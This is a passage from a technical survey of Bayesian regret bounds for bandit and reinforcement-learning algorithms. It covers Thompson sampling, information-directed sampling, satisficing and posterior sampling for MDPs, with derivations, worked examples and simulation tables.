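
If five of 20 projects are funded in each round, there are 15,504 possible sets. Over 10,000 rounds with a uniform prior over the best set, the linear bound is 982 and the semi-bandit bound is 196.

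### A coarser target for very large action sets

The linear bound still depends on the number of actions through $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$. With $2^{1000}$ equally likely actions in the earlier example, it would be 18,600 instead of 2,630. If the actions fill a ball and the best one has a continuous distribution, the entropy is infinite and the bound is useless. (Infinitely many actions are harmless if they form a polytope, because the best one is then always a corner, up to ties.)

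An action very close to the best one earns almost as much, so the learner does not need to identify the best one exactly. Russo and Van Roy first used this idea by changing the algorithm to sample from a finite grid of actions. Dong and Van Roy applied it to ordinary Thompson sampling by changing only the proof.

Replacing $A^*$ in the information ratio with a coarse description of it can make the ratio infinite, because a learner that already knows the description can still have a little regret in a round with no information left to gain. Dong and Van Roy therefore compare Thompson sampling with an imaginary learner, as follows.

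1. Divide the possible parameters into cells. If two parameters are in the same cell, acting on one when the other is true must cost at most $\epsilon$ in expected reward. Let $\psi$ be the cell that contains the true parameter.
2. In each cell, replace Thompson sampling's random draw with a lottery over at most two parameters. The lottery must have no higher an expected reward than the original draw, and must yield no more information about $\psi$. To see that one exists, plot each parameter as a point whose coordinates are the expected reward of its best action and the information that this action yields. The average for Thompson sampling lies in the convex hull of these points. Directly below it, on the lower edge of the hull, is a mixture of at most two points with the same reward and no more information.
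3. Imagine a learner that draws a cell from the posterior and then uses that cell's lottery. Compare its reward with that of a benchmark that uses the lottery of the true cell. The benchmark is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best action, and the imaginary learner earns no more than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's regret is therefore at most $\epsilon$ more than the imaginary learner's shortfall against the benchmark.
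4. Bound the squared shortfall by a constant $\tilde G$ times the imaginary learner's information gain. For linear rewards, the matrix argument gives $\tilde G = d/2$ again.
5. By step 2, Thompson sampling gains at least as much information about $\psi$. Its total gain over all rounds is at most $\mathbb{H}(\psi)$.

The same use of Cauchy–Schwarz as in the general theorem then gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tilde G\,\mathbb{H}(\psi)\,T} + \epsilon T.$$

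The imaginary learner exists only in the proof. Proofs for reinforcement learning use a similar device, called surrogate environments.

For a linear example, let the actions and parameters lie in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with mean reward $\tfrac12\phi(a)^\top\theta$. Parameters can share a cell if their best actions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and $(1+2/\epsilon)^d$ cells are enough. (Dong and Van Roy count $(1+1/\epsilon)^d$, but their covering allows actions in one cell to be $4\epsilon$ apart. The correction changes only a constant inside a logarithm.) For $d = 10$ and 100,000 rounds, the choice of $\epsilon$ trades the two terms against each other:

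| $\epsilon$ | Limit on $\mathbb{H}(\psi)$, in nats | Information term | Distortion $\epsilon T$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37.1 | 4,309 | 5,000 | 9,309 |
| 0.01 | 53.0 | 5,149 | 1,000 | 6,149 |
| 0.005 | 59.9 | 5,474 | 500 | 5,974 |
| 0.001 | 76.0 | 6,165 | 100 | 6,265 |

The best of these bounds, 5,974, holds for any number of actions. The entropy bound is lower for a million actions and exceeds 5,974 only when there are more than about $10^{31}$ equally likely actions. In general, setting $\epsilon$ proportional to $d/\sqrt T$ gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log T}$, which improves on the confidence-set bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$.

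Dong and Van Roy wrote out the proof for finite sets. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025) extended it to infinite and continuous ones in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*. For linear rewards between $-1$ and 1, they bound the regret by $2d\sqrt{T\log(\sqrt2 + 4\sqrt T/d)}$. They also bound the regret for rewards that need only change smoothly with the action, using the number of small balls needed to cover the action set. That result assumes that the imaginary learner's information ratio is bounded, which smoothness alone does not guarantee.

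### When the best action changes with the context

In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a context $X_t$, such as a patient's medical record, before it acts, and the best action depends on that context. Thompson sampling works with almost no change, taking the action that is best for the sampled parameter in the current context. The proof is harder to adapt because the optimal action $A_t^*$ now varies between rounds. Information about the best action in one round may be useless in the next, and the entropy of a single optimal action no longer bounds the total information gained.

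Neu, Papini and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Information Ratio*, illustrate the problem using an action whose loss reveals the best action in the current context but nothing about any other context. For example, its loss is 0.999 if action 3 is best and 0.9999 if action 4 is best. A policy that always chose this action would gain plenty of information about each $A_t^*$, so its information ratio would be low, but its regret would grow linearly.

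Neu and colleagues therefore make the parameter $\theta$ the target, because it stays the same in every round. Their *lifted information ratio* is

$$\rho_t = \frac{r_t^2}{I_t(\theta; R_t \mid X_t, A_t)},$$

where the denominator is the information that the reward gives about $\theta$, given the history, the context and the action. If $\rho_t$ never exceeds $\rho$, the earlier proof gives $\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\rho\,\mathbb{H}(\theta)\,T}$. The contexts need not be random. An opponent may choose them, even with full knowledge of the history, as long as the opponent does not know $\theta$.

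For 0–1 losses and $K$ actions, Neu and colleagues prove that $\rho_t \le 2K$. The older argument gives a tighter bound of $K/2$. Once the context is fixed, each round is an ordinary bandit round, so the ratio for $A_t^*$ is at most $K/2$. The lifted ratio cannot be larger, because $\theta$ determines $A_t^*$ and the reward is therefore at least as informative about $\theta$. The proof by Neu and colleagues can also replace $2K$ with twice the sum of the actions' expected losses, which is smaller than $K/2$ when the average expected loss is below 1/4. For linear losses, the bound is $d/2$, as before.

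Suppose a clinic has $K = 4$ treatments and 1,000 equally likely models of how patients respond. Over 100,000 patients, the regret bound is 2,351 with $\rho = 2K$ and 1,175 with $\rho = K/2$, regardless of how many kinds of patient there are.

The drawback of the lifted ratio is that $\mathbb{H}(\theta)$ includes uncertainty that does not affect decisions. If the same treatment is best for everyone under every model, the regret is zero, but the clinic's bound remains 1,175.

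A continuous parameter also has infinite entropy. Neu and colleagues deal with this by rounding $\theta$ to a nearby point on a grid. If the log-probability of each outcome changes by at most $C\epsilon$ when $\theta$ moves by $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\rho\,T\,(\log N_\epsilon + 2\epsilon C T)},$$

where $N_\epsilon$ is the number of grid points needed to have one within $\epsilon$ of every parameter. Here the rounding error adds to the information budget, inside the square root, whereas Dong and Van Roy add it to the regret. This version needs a limit only on Thompson sampling's own ratio, which can be much easier to analyse than the imaginary learner's.

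### Logistic rewards and regression trees

The difference matters for *logistic bandits*, a standard model of clicks and other yes-or-no responses. Action $a$ succeeds with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta\phi(a)^\top\theta}}{1 + e^{\beta\phi(a)^\top\theta}}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, a small change in the action can turn almost certain success into almost certain failure. This should often make good actions easier to recognise, but most earlier regret bounds grow like $e^\beta$ because they depend on the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. For $\beta = 10$, this ratio is about 5,500 if $\phi(a)^\top\theta$ ranges from $-1$ to 1.

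Dong and Van Roy conjectured in 2018 that the imaginary learner's ratio is at most $d/2$ for every $\beta$. It was below $d/2$ in all the problems they randomly generated, which had 2 to 20 dimensions and four values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 100. Neu and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on $\beta$ with a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dKT}$, up to logarithmic factors, but this bound is useless when the number of actions $K$ is very large.

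In December 2024, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, removed the dependence on $K$ as well. They assume that $\beta$ is known and that the actions and parameters lie in the unit ball. Their result also depends on how well the actions match the possible parameters, which they measure by

$$\alpha = \min_\theta\max_a \phi(a)^\top\theta.$$

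Thompson sampling's information ratio is at most $\frac92 d/\alpha^2$ for every $\beta$. Rounding the parameter as Neu and colleagues do gives a regret bound of order $(d/\alpha)\sqrt{T\log(\beta T/d)}$. With $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and 100,000 rounds, the explicit bound rises from about 24,500 at $\beta = 10$ to 26,500 at $\beta = 100$.

The best case, $\alpha = 1$, occurs when every possible parameter has length 1 and is also an available action. If some possible parameter is nearly at right angles to every action, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the bound is useless. Some dependence on $\beta$ is also unavoidable. Gouverneur and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Dong, Ma and Van Roy that no bound of the form $f(\alpha)\,p(d)\,T^{1-c}$, with $p$ a polynomial and $c > 0$, can hold for all $\beta$. They also found an error in the 2019 paper's regret bound for Thompson sampling. The paper limits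 the ordinary ratio but then applies a theorem that requires a limit on the imaginary learner's ratio.

Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BFTS*, apply the lifted ratio to regression trees. A regression tree splits the contexts by a series of thresholds, such as age above 50, and predicts a constant for each resulting group. Their prior, known as BART, models each action's mean reward as a sum of $m$ random trees. They bound the Bayesian regret by

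$$K\sigma\sqrt{2Tm\Psi_T},$$

where $\Psi_T$ grows only logarithmically in $T$, in the number of context features and in the number of possible thresholds. The information budget has two parts: the entropy of the trees' shapes, and the information that rewards can provide about the constants. The bound grows with $K$ and not $\sqrt K$ because each action has its own independent set of trees, so the budget is also proportional to $K$.

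The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, contexts drawn independently from one distribution, thresholds on a fixed grid, and mean rewards drawn from the prior. It also assumes exact samples from the posterior, which the practical algorithm can only approximate by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In an offline evaluation on data from Drink Less, a mobile-health trial, the practical algorithm improved engagement by more than 30% over the policy in use.

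The constant in the bound needs correcting. The proof bounds the lifted ratio by $2K\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is only the noise variance and leaves out the learner's uncertainty about the means. For example, if two arms have independent standard Gaussian priors on their means and the noise variance is 0.01, this bound is 0.04, but the ratio in the first round is 0.14. The $\sqrt T$ rate should still hold with a larger constant.

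### Confidence widths from information gain

The confidence-set proof and the information-ratio proof can also be combined. Lu and Van Roy (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, set the width of each action's confidence interval in proportion to the square root of the information that the action would yield. Suppose that, with posterior probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, every action $a$ satisfies

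$$\big|\mu_a(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_t[\mu_a(\theta)]\big| \le \frac{\Lambda}{2}\sqrt{I_t(\theta; Y_a)},$$

where $Y_a$ is what the learner would observe after choosing $a$. If rewards span a range of at most $B$, then

$$r_t \le \Lambda\sqrt{I_t(\theta; A_t, Y_{A_t})} + \delta B.$$

Apart from the small error term, this bounds the lifted ratio by $\Lambda^2$. The result also applies to a UCB rule that uses the upper ends of these intervals.

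In the linear-Gaussian model, an action whose mean reward has posterior variance $s^2$ yields $\tfrac12\log(1 + s^2/\sigma^2)$ nats of information. In the earlier example with features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the initial variances are 1 and 2, so the first arm would yield 0.35 nats if pulled first, and the second would yield 0.55. The posterior standard deviation $s$ is at most a constant times the square root of this information, so Gaussian confidence intervals meet the condition.

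This approach needs no rounding, although a Gaussian parameter has infinite entropy, because noisy rewards can reveal only a limited amount about it. If feature vectors have length at most 1, Lu and Van Roy bound the total information over $T$ rounds by

$$\tfrac12\, d\log\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda T}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the prior covariance. For $d = 10$, $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$ and 100,000 rounds, this is 57.6 nats.

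The resulting regret bound is loose because the intervals must hold for all actions at once. With $2^{20}$ actions, it is about 59,600, whereas the matrix argument gives about 7,450 for a comparable problem with Gaussian rewards. But the matrix argument uses information about the optimal action. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding target is the optimal policy, and the information gained about it is hard to calculate. Information about the whole environment is easier to handle because the chain rule splits it into contributions from the individual steps of an episode.

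## Choosing actions by the information ratio when Thompson sampling learns slowly

Thompson sampling only pulls arms that could be the best, but sometimes the quickest way to find the best arm is to pull one that cannot be the best. In the earlier example, arm 0 gives a small reward that reveals which of 100 other arms is the good one, but Thompson sampling never pulls arm 0 and has an expected regret of 49.5. UCB rules fail in the same way, because an arm that is certainly inferior never has the highest upper confidence bound.

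The information ratio exposes the mistake in the first round:

| First pull | Expected regret | Information gain (nats) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 | 0.974 | 4.605 | 0.21 |
| Any other arm | 0.990 | 0.056 | 17.5 |

Russo and Van Roy give a second example that is closer to practice. Exactly one of $d$ features matters, and each is equally likely to be that feature. An action is any set of features. Its reward is 1 divided by the size of the set if it contains the feature that matters, and 0 otherwise. The best action is that feature alone, so Thompson sampling tries single features. With $d = 1{,}024$, its expected regret is 511.5.

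Doubling the size of a set doubles the chance that it contains the right feature but halves the reward if it does, so every set of untested features has the same expected reward. The learner can therefore test half of these features at once without lowering its expected reward, and the result rules out half of the candidates. This halving search takes 10 rounds and has an expected regret of about 9. The first-round information ratio is 1.44 for halving and 129 for Thompson sampling.

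The example depends on noise-free rewards. If rewards had Gaussian noise of variance 1, the learner would need about 260,000 pulls to tell the first reward of 2/1,024 from 0. Single features would then give more information per pull than large sets.

### Minimising the ratio

*Information-directed sampling* (IDS) picks the action distribution with the smallest information ratio. Write $r_t(a)$ for the expected regret of action $a$ given the history, and $g_t(a)$ for the information that it would yield about $A^*$. In each round, IDS solves

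$$\pi_t \in \arg\min_\pi \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_t(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g_t(a)}$$

and draws its action from $\pi_t$. In the two examples above, this means pulling arm 0 and searching by halving.

Neither example forces the learner to give up reward for information. We can create that trade-off in the two-arm example, where the success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in an unknown order, by adding a test that gives no reward but reveals which arm is better.

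| First action | Expected regret | Information gain (nats) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.497 |
| The test | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.519 |
| The test with probability 0.14, otherwise an arm | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.253 |

IDS uses the mixture in the last row and recalculates it after every pull. Its expected regret over an unlimited horizon is about 1.2. Thompson sampling never takes the test, and its expected regret is 3.4. The best policy takes the test immediately and has a regret of 0.6. IDS does not follow this policy because it optimizes only for the current round.

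A rule that depends only on the posterior has to randomise. In the earlier example where arm 1 succeeds half the time and arm 2 with probability 3/4 or 1/4, a deterministic rule that ever pulls arm 1 keeps pulling it forever, as the greedy learner did. A rule that pulls arm 2 at every posterior continues even when arm 2 is almost certainly worse. Either way, regret grows linearly for some prior. When arm 2 is the better arm with prior probability 1/4, IDS pulls it with probability 1/2 and Thompson sampling with probability 1/4.

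Another rule, the *knowledge gradient*, values a pull by how much one observation would improve the learner's next greedy choice. In this example, one success raises arm 2's expected reward only to 0.5, the same as arm 1's. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying arm 2 and never selects it, even though several successes in a row would change the best choice.

### Why two actions are enough

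IDS never needs to mix more than two actions, however many there are. To see why, we can plot each action as a point, with expected regret $r$ on the horizontal axis and information gain $g$ on the vertical axis. Mixtures of actions fill the convex hull of these points. If $\Psi$ is the smallest ratio $r^2/g$ that any mixture achieves, the whole hull lies on or below the parabola $g = r^2/\Psi$ and touches it at the mixture that IDS uses.

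The region above the parabola is also convex, so the tangent at that point separates it from the hull. No action lies above the tangent, and the mixture lies on it, so every action in the mixture also lies on it. Mixing the two outermost of these actions can produce any point between them, including the one IDS uses.

The tangent also limits the expected regret that IDS accepts in order to explore. It crosses the horizontal axis at half the expected regret of IDS. Every action lies on or below the tangent and has nonnegative information gain, so its expected regret is at least half that of IDS. In any round, IDS therefore has at most twice the expected regret of the greedy action.

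With finitely many possible outcomes, the learner can compute IDS from posterior samples as follows:

1. Draw $M$ environments from the posterior and find the best action in each. The fraction in which action $b$ is best estimates $\Pr(A^* = b)$.
2. For each action $a$, average its mean reward over the samples. Subtract this from the average reward of the best action to get $r(a)$.
3. For each action $a$, outcome $y$ and possible best action $b$, estimate $\Pr(A^* = b, Y_a = y)$. To do this, add up the probability of $y$ in the samples where $b$ is best, and divide by $M$. The mutual information between $A^*$ and $Y_a$ is $g(a)$.
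4. For each pair of actions in which $b$ has both higher regret and higher information gain than $a$, the best probability of choosing $b$ is
$$q = \frac{r(a)}{r(b)-r(a)} - \frac{2g(a)}{g(b)-g(a)},$$
cut off at 0 and 1.
5. Compare the ratios of these mixtures and of the single actions, and draw from the distribution with the smallest.

If no action yields any information, the learner takes the one with the lowest expected regret.

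### Bounds and simulations

Thompson sampling's action distribution is one of the candidates in the minimisation that defines IDS, so after any history the information ratio of IDS is no larger than that of Thompson sampling. By the general theorem, IDS then has the same regret bounds as Thompson sampling, including $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\,T}$ for $K$ arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out that essentially all known bounds on the information ratio apply to IDS.

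This argument does not prove that IDS has lower regret than Thompson sampling. The two rules lead to different histories, and a smaller ratio in each round need not mean a smaller total. Russo and Van Roy compared them in simulations with 2,000 trials per problem, using a faster approximation to IDS for the last two:

| Problem | Mean regret, IDS | Mean regret, Thompson sampling | 95th percentile, IDS | 95th percentile, Thompson sampling |
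|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, rewards of 0 or 1 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| 10 arms, Gaussian rewards | 58.4 | 69.1 | 158.1 | 126.5 |
| 30 arms, linear in 5 features | 29.2 | 38.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

IDS had the lower mean regret each time, even though the arms in the first two problems are independent, so pulling one gives no information about another's reward. But its bad runs were no better in the linear problem and clearly worse in the Gaussian one. A UCB rule with its bonus tuned to the problem matched IDS in the linear problem, with a mean regret of 29.1, and beat it in the Gaussian one, with 53.8.

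### When information is expensive

In some problems, no policy has a bounded information ratio. The learner then needs a different power of regret. Suppose that for some $p \ge 2$ and constant $G$, every round and history satisfies $r_t^p \le G g_t$. The expected sum of $r_t^p$ is then at most $G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)$, and the earlier conversion from sums of powers to regret, which is Hölder's inequality, gives

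$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le T^{1-1/p}\big(G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the general theorem, and with $p = 3$ the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$.

The larger power is needed when good actions yield almost no information and informative actions have high regret. Suppose the learner's best guess has expected regret $\epsilon$ and yields no information. A noisy test has regret 1 and yields about $\epsilon^2$ nats, because small differences are hard to detect. If the learner tests with small probability $\gamma$, its regret is about $\epsilon + \gamma$ and its information gain is $\gamma\epsilon^2$.

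The smallest value of $r^2/g$ is then about $4/\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but the smallest value of $r^3/g$ is about 6.75 for every small $\epsilon$. The $T^{2/3}$ rate also follows from counting tests. The learner needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ tests to find the better action, which adds about $1/\epsilon^2$ to its regret, while guessing adds up to $\epsilon T$. These two amounts are equal when $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$, and both are then $T^{2/3}$.

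If ordinary pulls reveal the difference, the learner gains about $\epsilon^2$ nats at a regret of only $\epsilon$, so the ratio of squared regret to information gain stays bounded. Minimax results for partial monitoring, where learners may not see their own rewards, use a similar distinction to classify feedback structures.

Hao, Lattimore and Deng (2021), in *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits*, study a problem in which only $s$ of $d$ features affect the reward. Some actions test many features at once but carry a fixed penalty, and the best actions involve only a few features each. Whether the learner needs the penalised actions depends on the horizon. If there are fewer rounds than features, it has to use them, and regret must grow like $T^{2/3}$. Optimistic algorithms avoid the penalised actions because those actions are certainly inferior, and Hao and colleagues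 prove that a standard class of optimistic algorithms has almost linear regret here.

With many more rounds, a learner does not need the penalised actions, and the best rate is $\sqrt{sdT}$. IDS has a Bayesian regret bound of order $\min\{sT^{2/3}, \sqrt{sdT}\}$, up to logarithmic factors. If 5 of 10,000 features matter, the first term is smaller until about 8 billion rounds. The learner does not have to know which case applies. It also does not have to change the power in its objective, because for $p = 3$ the ratio of ordinary IDS is at most twice the smallest possible.

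### Settling for a good enough arm

Finding the best arm may not be worth the effort when there are very many arms. Suppose there are infinitely many, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some untried arm is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling never pulls the same arm twice, and its average regret stays at 0.5 per round. IDS does not fix this if it targets the best arm, because no finite amount of data can identify that arm.

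Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, change what the learner looks for. *Satisficing* means accepting the first option that is good enough. Their algorithm has a tolerance $\epsilon$ and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an environment from the posterior and find its best arm.
2. Check whether any arm the learner has already pulled is within $\epsilon$ of that arm in the sampled environment.
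3. If so, pull the earliest such arm. Otherwise, pull the best arm in the sample.

In the infinite example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner tries 10 arms on average to find one that pays at least 0.9. It then stays with that arm, and its regret averages 0.05 per round. The learner's target is the first arm it tries that pays at least 0.9. This target has an entropy of only 3.25 nats, while the entropy of the best arm is infinite.

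Russo and colleagues measure discounted regret, which gives a round $t$ steps ahead weight $\alpha^t$. Thompson sampling's discounted regret is $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, and satisficing with $\epsilon = \sqrt{1-\alpha}$ reduces it to at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.99$, discounted regret is 50 with Thompson sampling and at most 10 with satisficing.

They also simulated four problems with 250 arms, designed so that a near-optimal arm would be much easier to find than the best one. Rewards were noise-free in the first problem, 0 or 1 in the second, Gaussian in the third, and linear in 250 features in the fourth. Averaged over 5,000 runs of 500 rounds each, satisficing reduced regret faster in the early rounds of all four. With finitely many arms and a long enough horizon, Thompson sampling would overtake satisficing, because it keeps improving after satisficing has settled on a near-optimal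 arm.

A more general approach is to calculate how much information a good enough decision requires. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, do this for Markov decision processes with the *rate-distortion function*. If $M$ is the true environment and $\tilde M$ a simplified version of it, this function is

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde M}\, I(M;\tilde M) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[d(M,\tilde M)] \le D,$$

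where $d$ measures the error that planning with $\tilde M$ introduces. A larger $D$ allows a simpler target. Their algorithm draws an environment from the posterior, simplifies it in this optimal way, and acts on the result.

### The cost of estimating information

Thompson sampling needs one posterior sample per round, whereas IDS needs an estimate of every action's regret and information gain. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations with 0–1 rewards, IDS took 0.011 seconds to choose among 10 arms and 0.19 seconds to choose among 70. Thompson sampling took less than 0.00003 seconds in both cases. The longer IDS time hardly matters in a clinical trial, but it could rule IDS out for a busy website.

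Estimation errors are another problem. IDS divides by the information gain, so a small error can change the ratio greatly when the true gain is close to zero. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, measure how these errors affect the regret bound. In their problems, the learner knows which variables affect which others but not how strongly, and an action sets some of the variables. For example, a clinic can choose a treatment but cannot change a patient's age. Data from one treatment can then improve the estimates for another.

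With 1,000 posterior samples and nine actions, the guaranteed margin of error for the estimated information gain is 3.82 nats. Observing a reward of 0 or 1 can yield at most 0.69 nats, so the regret bound is useless at this sample size. The practical algorithm uses the estimates without the margins. It had lower average regret than Thompson sampling with the same causal model on all three simulated tasks, over 500 trials each. The tasks had only three to nine actions, and the learner was given the correct causal graph.

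Exact calculation would restore the usual bound, but that bound hardly reflects the causal structure. In one example with three actions, the causal prior lowers the entropy of the best action from 1.10 to 0.92 nats, which tightens the bound by only 9%. The bound still uses the worst-case ratio $K/2$, which does not account for what one action reveals about another.

### Choosing what to learn about

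IDS also depends on what the learner is trying to find out. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a recommender that may show a customer any selection of $n$ products. The customer picks a favourite from the selection, and the reward is 1 if that product is the customer's top choice overall, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Showing every product is always optimal, so the learner has nothing to find out.

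Suppose a learner maximises expected reward plus 0.2 times the information gain about the customer's full ranking. With 1,000 products, it hides the customer's favourites one by one to discover what comes next, and loses about 846 in total reward before it stops. IDS shows every product from the start. A ratio rule would avoid this mistake even if its target were the full ranking, because an action with zero regret has a ratio of zero. In other problems, that rule could still sacrifice reward for information that does not affect its decisions.

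With several objectives, the right target depends on how one measures regret. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, consider vector rewards, such as a treatment's effectiveness and safety. An action is *Pareto-optimal* if no other action is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If regret counts the pulls of actions that are not Pareto-optimal, a natural target is the set of Pareto-optimal actions, which has entropy at most $K\log 2$.

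Elahi and colleagues analyze a variant of Thompson sampling that occasionally explores uniformly. For this target, they show that its expected number of mistakes over $T$ rounds is at most $(2 + 2\mathbb{H}/\kappa)\sqrt T$, where $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the target and $\kappa$ measures how easily the learner can tell the candidate sets apart. In an example with two equally likely environments and $\kappa = 0.02$, the bound is about $71\sqrt T$, which exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about 5,000.

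If the candidate sets become harder to distinguish over time, with $\kappa$ falling like $t^{-\beta}$, the default version of this algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee only for $\beta < 1/2$. IDS has one for every $\beta < 1$, which Thompson sampling can match only with an exploration schedule tuned to $\beta$.

The Pareto set is too coarse a target when regret measures how far an action falls short, because two environments can have the same Pareto-optimal actions but very different shortfalls for the others. Elahi and colleagues therefore use the full parameter $\theta$ as the target for this kind of regret, which increases the information budget.

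## Posterior sampling in Markov decision processes

A bandit learner sees a reward after every pull, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) the learner may have to take many correct actions in a row before it finds out anything useful. Posterior sampling still works if the learner draws a complete MDP from the posterior and follows that MDP's optimal policy for a whole episode. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed this method as a heuristic under the name Bayesian dynamic programming. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved a regret bound for it and renamed it *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL), because the method neither computes nor approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

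### The algorithm

The MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, so $K$ no longer counts arms. Steps run from 1 to $H$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every episode starts in the same state $s_1$. PSRL works as follows:

1. Choose a prior over MDPs.
2. At the start of episode $k$, draw one MDP $M_k$ from the posterior.
3. Compute the optimal policy $\pi_k$ for $M_k$.
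4. Follow $\pi_k$ for all $H$ steps.
5. Update the posterior with the observed states and rewards, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is ordinary planning in a known MDP. The learner works backwards from the end of the episode, starting with $V_{H+1} = 0$ and computing

$$V_h(s) = \max_a\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') \Big\}.$$

This takes about $S^2AH$ multiplications, or 800,000 for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps.

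The usual prior for the transitions is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one parameter for each possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the parameter of the state the learner reached. Suppose an action in a given state can lead to three next states and the prior parameters are $(1,1,1)$. If the learner takes this action four times from that state, reaching the first next state three times and the second once, the parameters become $(4,2,1)$ and the posterior mean probabilities are $4/7$, $2/7$ and $1/7$.

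### Why one sample lasts a whole episode

Suppose each episode starts in the middle of a chain of states, 20 steps from either end, and lasts 20 steps. Only one end gives a reward, which is 1, and it is equally likely to be either end. PSRL samples a hypothesis about which end has the reward and walks all the way there. The first episode reveals which end has the reward, so PSRL's expected total regret is 0.5.

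Now suppose the learner draws a new hypothesis before every step and moves towards the end that has the reward under that hypothesis. It learns nothing on the way, so each move is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others. It reaches an end only if all 20 moves go the same way, which happens about once in 524,000 episodes. Its expected regret before it learns which end has the reward is therefore also about 524,000.

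Each move still satisfies probability matching, because either direction is optimal at the start with probability 1/2, but the whole sequence of moves does not. An optimal policy goes 20 steps left or 20 steps right, while resampling at every step makes all $2^{20}$ sequences equally likely. Russo and colleagues use a similar chain to illustrate *deep exploration*, which means following a consistent plan of exploration over many steps.

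If a problem has no natural episodes, the learner needs another rule for when to resample. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Strens suggested keeping a hypothesis for about as many steps as the learner needs to plan ahead.

Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a standard problem with six states in a row. The agent can always swim left, with the current, to a small reward, but its attempts to swim right to a much larger one often fail. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's total regret averaged 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound.

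### The basic proof

Write $V_h^M(s)$ for the optimal value in MDP $M$ from state $s$ at step $h$, and $V_h^{M,\pi}(s)$ for the value of policy $\pi$. If $M^*$ is the true MDP, the regret of episode $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = V_1^{M^*}(s_1) - V_1^{M^*,\pi_k}(s_1).$$

The first term is hard to bound directly, because it depends on an optimal policy that the learner may never have tried. But given the history before the episode, $M_k$ and $M^*$ have the same distribution, so their optimal values have the same expectation. We can therefore replace $V_1^{M^*}(s_1)$ by $V_1^{M_k}(s_1)$. Since $\pi_k$ is optimal in $M_k$, this gives

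$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_1^{M_k,\pi_k}(s_1) - V_1^{M^*,\pi_k}(s_1)\big].$$

Both terms now measure the value of the policy the learner follows, so the learner's expected regret is the average amount by which the sampled MDP overstates that value. In the first episode on the chain, for example, the sampled MDP gives the chosen walk a value of 1, but the walk's true expected value is 0.5.

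The next step breaks this overstatement into one-step errors. For the state $s_h$ and action $a_h$ at step $h$, let

$$e_h = r_{M_k}(s_h,a_h) - r_{M^*}(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'}\big(P_{M_k}(s'\mid s_h,a_h) - P_{M^*}(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big)V_{h+1}^{M_k}(s').$$

Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0, and the probability of reaching the first is 0.7 in the sampled MDP and 0.5 in the true one. If the reward estimate is correct, the one-step error is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$.

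At step 1, the total overstatement is $e_1$ plus the expected overstatement at the state the learner reaches next. The same split applies at step 2, and so on until nothing remains after step $H$. The expected regret of the episode is therefore the expected sum of the one-step errors,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H e_h\Big],$$

along the learner's path through the true MDP. The errors involve only the states and actions on this path, and those are the ones the learner collects data about.

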